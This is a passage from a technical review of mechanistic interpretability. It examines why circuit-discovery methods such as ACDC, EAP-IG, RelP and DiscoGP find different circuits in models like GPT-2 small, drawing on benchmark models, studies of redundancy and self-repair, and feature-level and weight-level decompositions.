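The most direct way to test the methods is on a model whose circuit we know in advance. Early comparisons instead checked them against circuits that people had found by hand, which are an unreliable reference. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that patching the first MLP block in GPT-2 small changes the answer on 99.9% of IOI sentences. The circuit usually used as the reference for IOI omits this block because Wang and colleagues did not study it.

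Tracr, a tool from 2023, avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on two Tracr models, and none fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the reference circuit used for grading. Conmy and colleagues had searched with interchange ablation, which replaces an edge's value with its value on another input, but graded the results against the circuit under zero ablation, which sets the value to zero. One of the models computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". It has an edge from the input to an attention head that carries information used only to tell positions apart. Positions are the same in every input, so interchange ablation of this edge changes nothing, while zero ablation destroys the information. The edge therefore belongs to the zero-ablation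 circuit but not the interchange-ablation one.

Once Miller and colleagues matched the two, and adapted the other two methods to score edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. At the right cut-off, the three methods therefore agree exactly on each circuit. This is the best evidence for the view that the methods are at fault, because these models certainly have a small circuit and the apparent failures disappeared when the methods were applied to the same question.

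But these cases are very easy, for reasons that don't apply to trained language models. Only one attention head and one MLP block do anything in the "x" model. Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and no features are in superposition (sharing dimensions as overlapping directions).

Gupta and colleagues built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers, to be more realistic. They assigned each step of a known program to particular parts of a transformer, then trained the transformer with three goals:

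- It has to give the right answers.
- When the experimenter swaps in a value from another input at a part assigned to the program, the output has to change just as the program's would.
- When the experimenter does the same at any other part, the output must not change.

The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained model, and the circuits seem harder to find than in Tracr models. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the transformers, using AUROC to measure how well each ranked the true edges. ACDC did best, though not significantly better than EAP-IG, and plain EAP did poorly. They suspect EAP did poorly because the training left very small gradients. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, by contrast, found that EAP also ranked known circuits well, so how well a method recovers a circuit depends on how the test models were made.

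*MIB* includes another model of this type, which performs a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The table shows each method's AUROC on that model next to its faithfulness score on IOI in GPT-2 small. The faithfulness score is the average distance from the full model's behaviour across all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (AUROC) | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI |
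|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS, which learns a mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Even the best method here ranks an average circuit edge below 19% of the edges outside the circuit. Exact patching gives the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but is the worst at recovering the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that it may have been run on too few examples because it is so slow. But too little data should push its score towards 0.5, and a score of 0.28 means that it mostly ranked circuit edges below the others. EAP with mean ablation recovers the known circuit well but has poor faithfulness, partly because *MIB* tests faithfulness with interchange ablation, which favours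 circuits found the same way. The recovery and faithfulness figures come from different models, but they give no reason to assume that the more faithful method is closer to the true circuit.

We most need to know whether methods agree more when the circuit really is small. *InterpBench* and *MIB* don't answer this, because neither reports the overlap between different methods' circuits, and similar AUROCs don't imply a high overlap. The known circuits are also not always small. In Gupta and colleagues' version of the IOI model, each step of the circuit occupies an entire layer of a six-layer network. Their models and known circuits are public, so someone could run several methods on all the models, cut each ranking off at the true circuit's size, and check how overlap varies with circuit size. A full calibration would also need models built to compute in a distributed way, which neither benchmark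 has.

High agreement on such models would still be limited evidence about language models. The *InterpBench* transformers are tiny, and each does only one task, so no part has to serve several purposes. Their training also rules out backup parts, because a backup would stop the output from changing when the experimenter patches the part it backs up. Even the known circuit depends on the type of ablation. In one model, zeroing a part outside the circuit changed a median of 75% of the outputs, although interchange ablation of the same parts changed almost none. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct or that zero ablation may be unreliable.

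### Whether newer methods converge

If better methods are converging on one circuit, their results should become more alike. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods that three teams submitted to *MIB*'s circuit track. One team noticed that EAP-IG can score the same edge as helpful in one sample of sentences and harmful in another. The team dropped such edges and also changed how it selected the rest. Its circuits matched or slightly improved on the earlier faithfulness scores in most settings, which fits the idea that noise had been adding spurious edges. Because the team made several changes at once, the gain may not come from dropping the unstable edges.

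On IOI in GPT-2 small, the new methods for which Arad and colleagues report a score all have a distance from the full model of 0.02 or 0.03, about the same as the older ones. These similar scores are little evidence of convergence, because small circuits barely affect the score. It averages over all sizes from 0 to 100% of the edges, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges make up only a fiftieth of the range. A method would score 0.03 if every circuit below 3% of the edges failed completely and every larger one matched the model perfectly. Arad and colleagues also don't report how much the new methods' circuits overlap, or how well any of them recovers *MIB*'s known circuit.

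The most relevant comparison is between EAP-IG and RelP, which both correct the errors of plain gradient estimates but still don't agree well. This suggests that those errors are not the main cause of disagreement, although part of the gap between the two may arise because they estimate slightly different quantities. Nobody has yet shown that, as methods improve, the circuits they find in language models become more similar.

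## The view that several small circuits do the same job

If the model contained several small circuits that each produced the behaviour, two methods could find completely different circuits and both circuits could be correct. Better methods would not then converge on one circuit.

### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practice, works through a minimal case. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is Y = A or B, so Y always equals X. There are four candidate circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. To test a candidate, we set every part outside it to 0 and compare its output with the full model's. If X is 1 with probability p, the error rates are as follows:

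| Circuit | Error |
|---|---|
| neither part | p |
| A alone | 0 |
| B alone | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |

Faithfulness rules out only the empty circuit. Preferring smaller circuits then rules out the circuit containing both A and B, which leaves A and B tied. No rule can break this tie without arbitrarily favouring one of them, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

Intervening on single parts does distinguish these circuits. If A alone were the whole mechanism, setting A to 0 would fix the output at 0. In the actual model the output still equals X, because B supplies it. The circuit containing only A therefore makes a wrong prediction whenever X is 1, and setting B to 0 rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result, and it is also the complete circuit in Hanna and colleagues' sense. This matters to anyone who wants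 to remove an unwanted behaviour, because deleting only A would change nothing.

In this example we know in advance where to intervene. In a large network, a second path may operate only on some inputs, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that expose it as an open problem.

The example also suggests which disagreements redundancy could explain. A method that learns a mask with a penalty for every edge will keep one path and drop the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the random seed. ACDC also keeps only one. But a method that scores every part separately, as EAP-IG and RelP do, gives A and B the same score, so it returns both or neither. Two paths in a real model would not be exact copies, so their scores could differ. Still, redundancy alone does not explain why one of those two methods returned only MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and the other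 only attention heads.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Some of the researchers who measured EAP-IG's sampling noise had also looked for multiple explanations directly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates.

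Larger networks had more explanations, each a combination of a circuit and an interpretation of it. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

These totals overstate the number of rival mechanisms. A working circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a second working circuit. The circuits also didn't have to be small. In the survey of different network sizes, a circuit could contain just under 70% of the network and still qualify. Some of the readings also barely differ. For instance, one circuit's output neuron can be read as "not P" or as "Q and not P", where P and Q are the neurons feeding it. These readings disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in that network.

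It is unclear how many circuits in a language model would do the same job. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, at least up to four. A language model has to learn far more than four tasks, so it might have fewer explanations for each. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

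### Self-repair

Language models contain some spare components, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using prompts that ask for facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output itself adds to the score of the model's answer. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with the output it gives on another prompt.

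For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers made up part of the loss. Without this compensation, the total effect should be at least as large, since the replacement removes the direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer caused a particular later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training, so its training had not obviously prepared it for this.

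Some self-repair involves no second path. McGrath and colleagues also saw late MLP layers that normally lower the answer's score but lowered it less once the attention layer's contribution was gone. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a score and a later MLP block always removes a third of what it receives. The net contribution is 2, so ablating the attention layer lowers the final score by only 2, even though the model has no backup for that layer.

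Later work suggests that this second kind is common. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families and found that self-repair was incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts. They traced some of it to rescaling in the final normalisation step and some to neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is ablated, neither of which is an alternative circuit.

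Similar corrections happen in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated, −1 means opposite). When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer in such a model should also remove the correction, which makes the layer look less important than it is. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

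Self-repair can make methods disagree, because a method based on ablation will underrate parts that a method based on direct effects ranks highly. Self-repair is evidence of redundancy only when another part takes over the same job, as the backup heads do.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Backup heads matter mainly after damage. Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that several circuits for the same task are active in the intact model. To find them, they modified DiscoGP, the mask-learning method that uses zero ablation. After one run has produced a circuit R, the next run minimises

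loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, the sparsity term penalises large circuits, and the completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task without it. The new term is

overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

where σ(lₑ) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search leans towards keeping edge e. The second run therefore pays for each edge it reuses.

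This search produced the pair of IOI circuits mentioned earlier, which have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges. The actual pair shares 96, twice as many, even though the search penalised sharing. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, about twelve times chance. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of English grammar, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5 to 11%, and every circuit reached at least 91% accuracy.

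The circuits differ more in their edges than in their nodes. Each of the two IOI circuits uses roughly 70% of the model's nodes, and their node overlap is 64%. A circuit with less than 4% of the edges can therefore be small by edge count but not by node count.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times and varied the settings of two other methods. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it visits the heads within a layer. For Edge Pruning, they compared a loss that requires the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word (KL divergence) with one that requires it only to get the task right.

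| Search on IOI in GPT-2 small | Average edges | Accuracy | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, different seeds | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 90.8% | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, match all probabilities | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 787 |
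| Edge Pruning, task only | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 644 |

Chen and colleagues take the 11 shared edges as evidence that there is no common mechanism to converge on. But the number of edges found in every run falls quickly with more runs. If each run found every edge of a single true circuit with 90% probability, only 12% of its edges would appear in all 20 runs. The total number of different edges is more informative. Twenty random circuits of 929 edges would cover about 14,300 different edges. The actual circuits covered 7,382, even though the penalty discouraged overlap, so the searches were drawing on a limited part of the graph.

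ACDC's results also look less varied than DiscoGP's. With interchange ablation, about half of an average circuit appeared in every run, regardless of the order of the heads. With zero ablation, the share was about 14%.

The Edge Pruning comparison is the most informative. When the circuit had to match all the model's probabilities, 45% of an average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 11% when it only had to choose the right name. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter loss keeps edges that serve the model's general output and not the task. The looser loss may also let the search find routes to the right name that the model doesn't rely on. In either case, the variety of circuits found depends partly on how closely the experimenter requires a circuit to match the model.

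Chen and colleagues repeated the DiscoGP search in another model, Pythia-160M, and again found circuits with few edges in common. These circuits were weaker, though, and on IOI they averaged about 80% accuracy with 7% of the edges.

### A circuit of three edges

The 11 edges that all 20 penalised circuits share achieve over 90% accuracy by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched this set for the smallest working circuit and found one with three edges, which reaches 86.7% accuracy. The circuit is a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (head 10.7, counting from zero), and then to the output.

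The 20 circuits share three edges that account for most of their accuracy on the task. When Chen and colleagues removed these edges from the circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. When they barred DiscoGP from using the three edges, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Most of the variation between circuits is therefore in the hundreds of additional edges that raise accuracy from about 87% to nearly 100%.

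Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the core is unnecessary. They split IOI into its two sentence patterns. In one, the name that should come next is mentioned first ("Jason and Dustin … Dustin gave it to"), and in the other it is mentioned second. For each pattern alone, they found accurate circuits that use under 3.5% of the edges and leave out the three-edge core. But splitting the task makes it much easier, because the right answer within each pattern is always in the same position. A circuit can therefore succeed without detecting which name occurs twice, so these results don't show that the model can do the full task without the core.

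They also removed the core edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is strange for a chain, since cutting one link already breaks it and cutting another should make little difference. The edges may have other effects on the model, but Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern. Cutting the edge from the input to the first MLP block also did surprisingly little, given that Gupta and colleagues changed nearly every answer by patching that block.

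Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as one of two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. In the full model, it attends mainly to the correct name and so lowers that name's score. This raises the question of how a circuit built around it could succeed.

The wiring suggests an explanation. The three-edge circuit supplies the head's value input but not its query or key, which determine where it attends. With those inputs at zero, every position has the same key, so the head must attend equally to all positions. Its output is then an average over the whole sentence, in which the repeated name counts twice. If the head lowers each name's score in proportion to its count, the repeated name's score falls about twice as much, and the other name ends with the higher score. Unlike Wang and colleagues' circuit, this one does not have to detect the repetition or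 direct attention away from it.

Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the head helps in isolation by doing something it doesn't do in the intact model, so a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being part of how the model normally produces it.

### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that different circuits for the same task should be common. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the model's outputs on each sentence, so that a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. They then compare the number of possible circuits with the number of distinguishable effects.

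Let a circuit have s of the graph's E edges, and let D be the number of output values to match, for example one logit difference for each test sentence. If no edge changes any value by more than B, each sum lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into steps of size δ gives at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

distinguishable effects. If there are more circuits than effects, at least two circuits must have the same effect to within δ. To guarantee that two such circuits also have low overlap, the proof requires

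C(E, s) / K > 1 + V

where C(E, s) is the number of circuits of size s, and V is the number of them that overlap too much with any given circuit.

This argument shows that two circuits match each other, but not that either one matches the full model. For example, two sets of 1,000 edges that never connect to the output match each other because neither has any effect, but both fail the task. To show that matching circuits do the task, the proof also needs a bound on each circuit's distance from the full model. Chen and colleagues assume this bound for every circuit, and later assert it for the matching pair without deriving it. If it held for every circuit, every circuit would do the task, which contradicts their experiments.

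The counting condition is also hard to meet. An example is GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, when each circuit has 1,000 edges, the maximum overlap is 0.05, and B = δ, which means one edge can shift an output by as much as the tolerance.

1. Two random circuits share about 31 edges on average. Exceeding an overlap of 0.05 takes at least 96 shared edges, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³.
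2. The condition therefore holds only if K is below about 2 × 10²².
3. With these values, K = 2,001^D. For D = 6 this is about 6 × 10¹⁹, which is small enough. For D = 7 it is about 1.3 × 10²³, which is too large.

The theorem therefore covers at most six output values, such as the logit differences on six sentences. If each edge could shift an output by only a hundredth of the tolerance, the theorem would cover up to 16 values. However, the proof counts only one edge per attention head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and makes the condition much harder to satisfy.

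The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so low-overlap circuits may be common even where it isn't met. But the theorem gives no reason to expect them on a realistic set of sentences, so the evidence for redundancy has to come from the experiments.

### Whether the intact model uses both circuits

If the two IOI circuits, A and B, were separate paths like those in the "A or B" example, removing A would leave B in place and the model would still do the task. Chen and colleagues tested this as part of their evaluation. Removing A leaves 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289, but accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly below guessing. Removing B has almost the same effect.

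There are two likely explanations. The 96 shared edges may be essential, in which case A and B are versions of one circuit with a common core. Or B may work in isolation but fail when thousands of other edges are active. An experimenter could tell these apart by removing all of A except the shared edges, which would leave B complete. If the model recovered, the loss of the shared edges would explain the failure. If it didn't, B's success in isolation would be weak evidence about how the intact model works.

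The failure also comes partly from the search, because the completeness term rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. Such a search tends to avoid cleanly separate paths, even if the model has them. The result therefore doesn't rule out redundancy in GPT-2, but it does undercut the claim that A and B are two independent mechanisms in normal operation.

Another concern is that the search may create a solution instead of finding one. DiscoGP makes 32,491 choices about which edges to keep and adjusts them until the answers are right, which resembles training a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a check for such cases. The experimenter applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. With N random copies,

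p = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (N + 1)

so 20 copies are enough to reach p = 0.048. The check can change a conclusion. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, could detect the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer. At no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT.

Chen and colleagues do not report a control that runs their search on a GPT-2 with random weights. If masks over that model could also do IOI with 3% of the edges, their results would show how powerful the search is but little about the trained model. One reason for concern is that Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

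These doubts also make such small circuits, including the three-edge one, weaker evidence against distributed computation. Someone who believes that the intact model spreads the work widely could reply that these circuits do the task differently. The Edge Pruning circuits that match all the model's probabilities are better evidence against that view, because they have to reproduce more of what the model does and still average only 1.5% of the edges.

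Even if the model uses both circuits, they might not be different mechanisms, because different edges can carry the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues examine this possibility with transfer tests.

### Disjoint sets of neurons

Newer models also provide some exploratory evidence. Yavuz (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, 2026) studied questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate step, such as who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

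Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 groups, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They appeared in 13 of the 15 groups where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

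This differs from having two circuits that each produce the right answer. If two paths each sufficed for "Scar", disrupting one would leave the answer unchanged, but here intervening on either set is enough to change it. The neurons' effects also roughly add up, which offers a simpler explanation than a duplicated mechanism. Disjoint sets can arise when many neurons each contribute a little and a small total shift is enough to change the answer. For example, if the correct answer leads by 2.5 logits and each of 12 neurons can shift the balance by 1, any three will change the answer, and the 12 can be divided into four such sets.

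Another of Yavuz's experiments is relevant to methods that use zero ablation, such as DiscoGP. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed but carried no detectable information about the particular question. Some of the damage from removing one of Chen and colleagues' circuits could have the same cause. Repeating their removal test with interchange ablation would preserve such signals and test more fairly whether the other circuit can take over.

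## The view that the circuit is small in other units

So far, the parts of a circuit have mostly been attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them. The model's designers chose these parts, and nothing in training forces each one to do a single job. If the model computes in units that don't match these parts, a behaviour could depend on a few of those units and still appear spread across many heads. Different methods would then return different lists because they all divide the model into the wrong units.

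### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features of its input than it has dimensions. It does this by representing each feature as a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. They trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the networks stored only the two most important, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon.

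Three features are enough to show the arithmetic. Let two neurons store features A, B and C as directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is active, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings. If A and B are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. If all three are active, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

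Suppose the task is to tell A from B, and the output is the reading for A minus the reading for B. In terms of neurons, the output is 1.5 × neuron 1 − 0.87 × neuron 2. In terms of features, it is 1.5 × A − 1.5 × B, and C has no effect. The table shows how far the output falls from its value when only A is active if an experimenter replaces one neuron or one feature.

| Source of the replacement value | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
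|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input with only B active | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Input with only C active | 2.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 seems to help with the task, work against it or do nothing, depending on the ablation. Two methods that use different ablations could therefore disagree about neuron 2 without either making a measurement error. When the units are features instead of neurons, A has the same score under every ablation, and C, which is irrelevant to the task, always scores zero. B's score still depends on the ablation, so better units would not remove every disagreement.

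In a larger layer, the computation can look distributed even though the task involves only two features. If A's direction has entries of equal size for 1,000 neurons, the neurons behave like the 1,000 equal edges in the earlier example, and two methods would pick mostly different neurons.

The same could happen with bigger parts. An MLP block that carries thousands of features would appear in the circuit for almost any task. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and blocks are stable but not specific to a task. But Elhage and colleagues worked with tiny networks and artificial data, and they say it is unclear how far their results apply to real models.

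### Learned features and attribution graphs

If features are the right units, one option is to recover them first and then build circuits from them. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this with SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They showed that the features are meaningful enough to be useful, since a classifier generalised better after they ablated the features that a person had judged irrelevant to its task.

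These circuits can still be large. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, who developed a rival approach, put them at thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. That is too many for a person to follow, even though it may be a small share of a large dictionary. SAEs also reproduce a model's activations only approximately. The usual evaluation adds the leftover error to the circuit as an extra node if its score is high enough, so a circuit of features may depend on a part of the activations that the SAE failed to break down.

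MLP blocks also make circuits hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block and predicting its output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for an 18-layer language model from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature influences later ones on a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues object that these graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are noisy unless one looks at a single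 prompt at a time.

A replacement can also predict the right outputs without computing them as the original does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), using a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The original model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, was 2.71. Transcoders trained one layer at a time added 0.13 to 0.19 to the loss when one replaced a single block, but 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. Transcoders trained together added as little as 0.32 when they replaced all four. But when each received the original model's activations instead of the other transcoders' output, they added 1.6 to 2.2, because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors rather than to copy the blocks.

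Dictionary size also affects what counts as one feature. In a larger dictionary, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features and found that 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary had two or more similar features in the larger one. The number of features in a circuit therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher picks. Bushnaq and colleagues are promoting a competing method, so independent tests on larger models would be valuable.

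### Neurons inside the MLP blocks

A small circuit may not require learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". The researchers built circuits from different kinds of units and measured how many units each kind of circuit needed.

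The most striking difference was between two descriptions of the same MLP block. A block computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the individual numbers in that output. The block performs the same computation in both cases, so this is strong evidence that a circuit's size depends on the units. The likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The block applies no such nonlinearity to the individual numbers in its output.

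Circuits made of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features when scored with integrated gradients, but scoring with RelP closed the gap. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them did almost as much damage as ablating every neuron. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to matching SAE features.

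But these 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The circuit contains only neurons, so the attention heads keep running outside it, much as the MLP blocks did in Wang and colleagues' search for the IOI circuit. Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness when they selected edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Chen and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, had few edges but included most of the model's nodes.

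Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but the other 234 remain unexplained.

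These results support one part of the view, that heads, whole blocks and the numbers in a block's output can all make a sparse computation look spread out. But the view has trouble explaining why methods disagree. If neurons are good units, methods should agree about them, yet EAP-IG's and RelP's neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.16 in Li and Subramani's study. That study used different models and tasks, and measurement error could explain some of the gap, since RelP's neuron circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients. Still, a sparse set of units is evidently not enough to make methods agree.

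### Pieces of the weights

Another option is to break up the model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few that matter for any given input.

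Their method was expensive because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper version, which writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece as reading from one direction, v_c, and writing to another, u_c. The piece measures how much of v_c is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of u_c to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

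Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their 67-million-parameter model in this way, except for the matrices that convert words to activations and back. This gave about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered for any one word. Running only the pieces that mattered raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A small share of the pieces therefore accounts for much of the model's performance, but leaving out the rest makes it noticeably worse.

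The decomposition also shows how a list of heads can mislead. One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous word, so researchers would normally label it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to two pieces that each span several heads, one in the query weights and one in the key weights. When they removed the interaction between the two pieces, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head where it had been high. A method that scores heads has to divide the credit for this one mechanism among several heads.

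#### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then searched in two ways for the pieces that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". The first search required the circuit to work when everything outside it was off. The second required it to work when the pieces outside it ran at random strengths, and also when an adversarial optimiser set those strengths to find the worst case. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the table shows the probability each circuit gives it.

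| Pieces outside the circuit | Circuit of 6 pieces | Circuit of 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| At random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| At strengths chosen by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The adversary exposes pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for "his" and another subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so a search that always switches off everything outside the circuit can leave out both. Switching off only the second would give the wrong answer. The six-piece circuit probably benefits from such omissions, since it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the circuit can produce the answer but cannot suppress computations that favour other answers. They expect many published circuits to have the same weakness, because most methods include no adversary.

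The stricter test makes the circuit 25 times larger, but it is still small. Each of the 10,000 pieces can act on any of the three words, so there are about 30,000 possible parts. The circuit uses 150 of them, or half a percent. Even this circuit falls short of the full model's probability under the adversary.

It is unclear how strong the adversary should be, so there is no agreed size for the circuit. An adversary that acted only on supposedly unimportant pieces moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts that normally do nothing.

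The circuits also depend on the sentence. For "The prince lost", the second search found 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit. That is an overlap of 0.44 for two nearly identical sentences. Some of the difference is appropriate, because one circuit has to produce "her" and the other "his".

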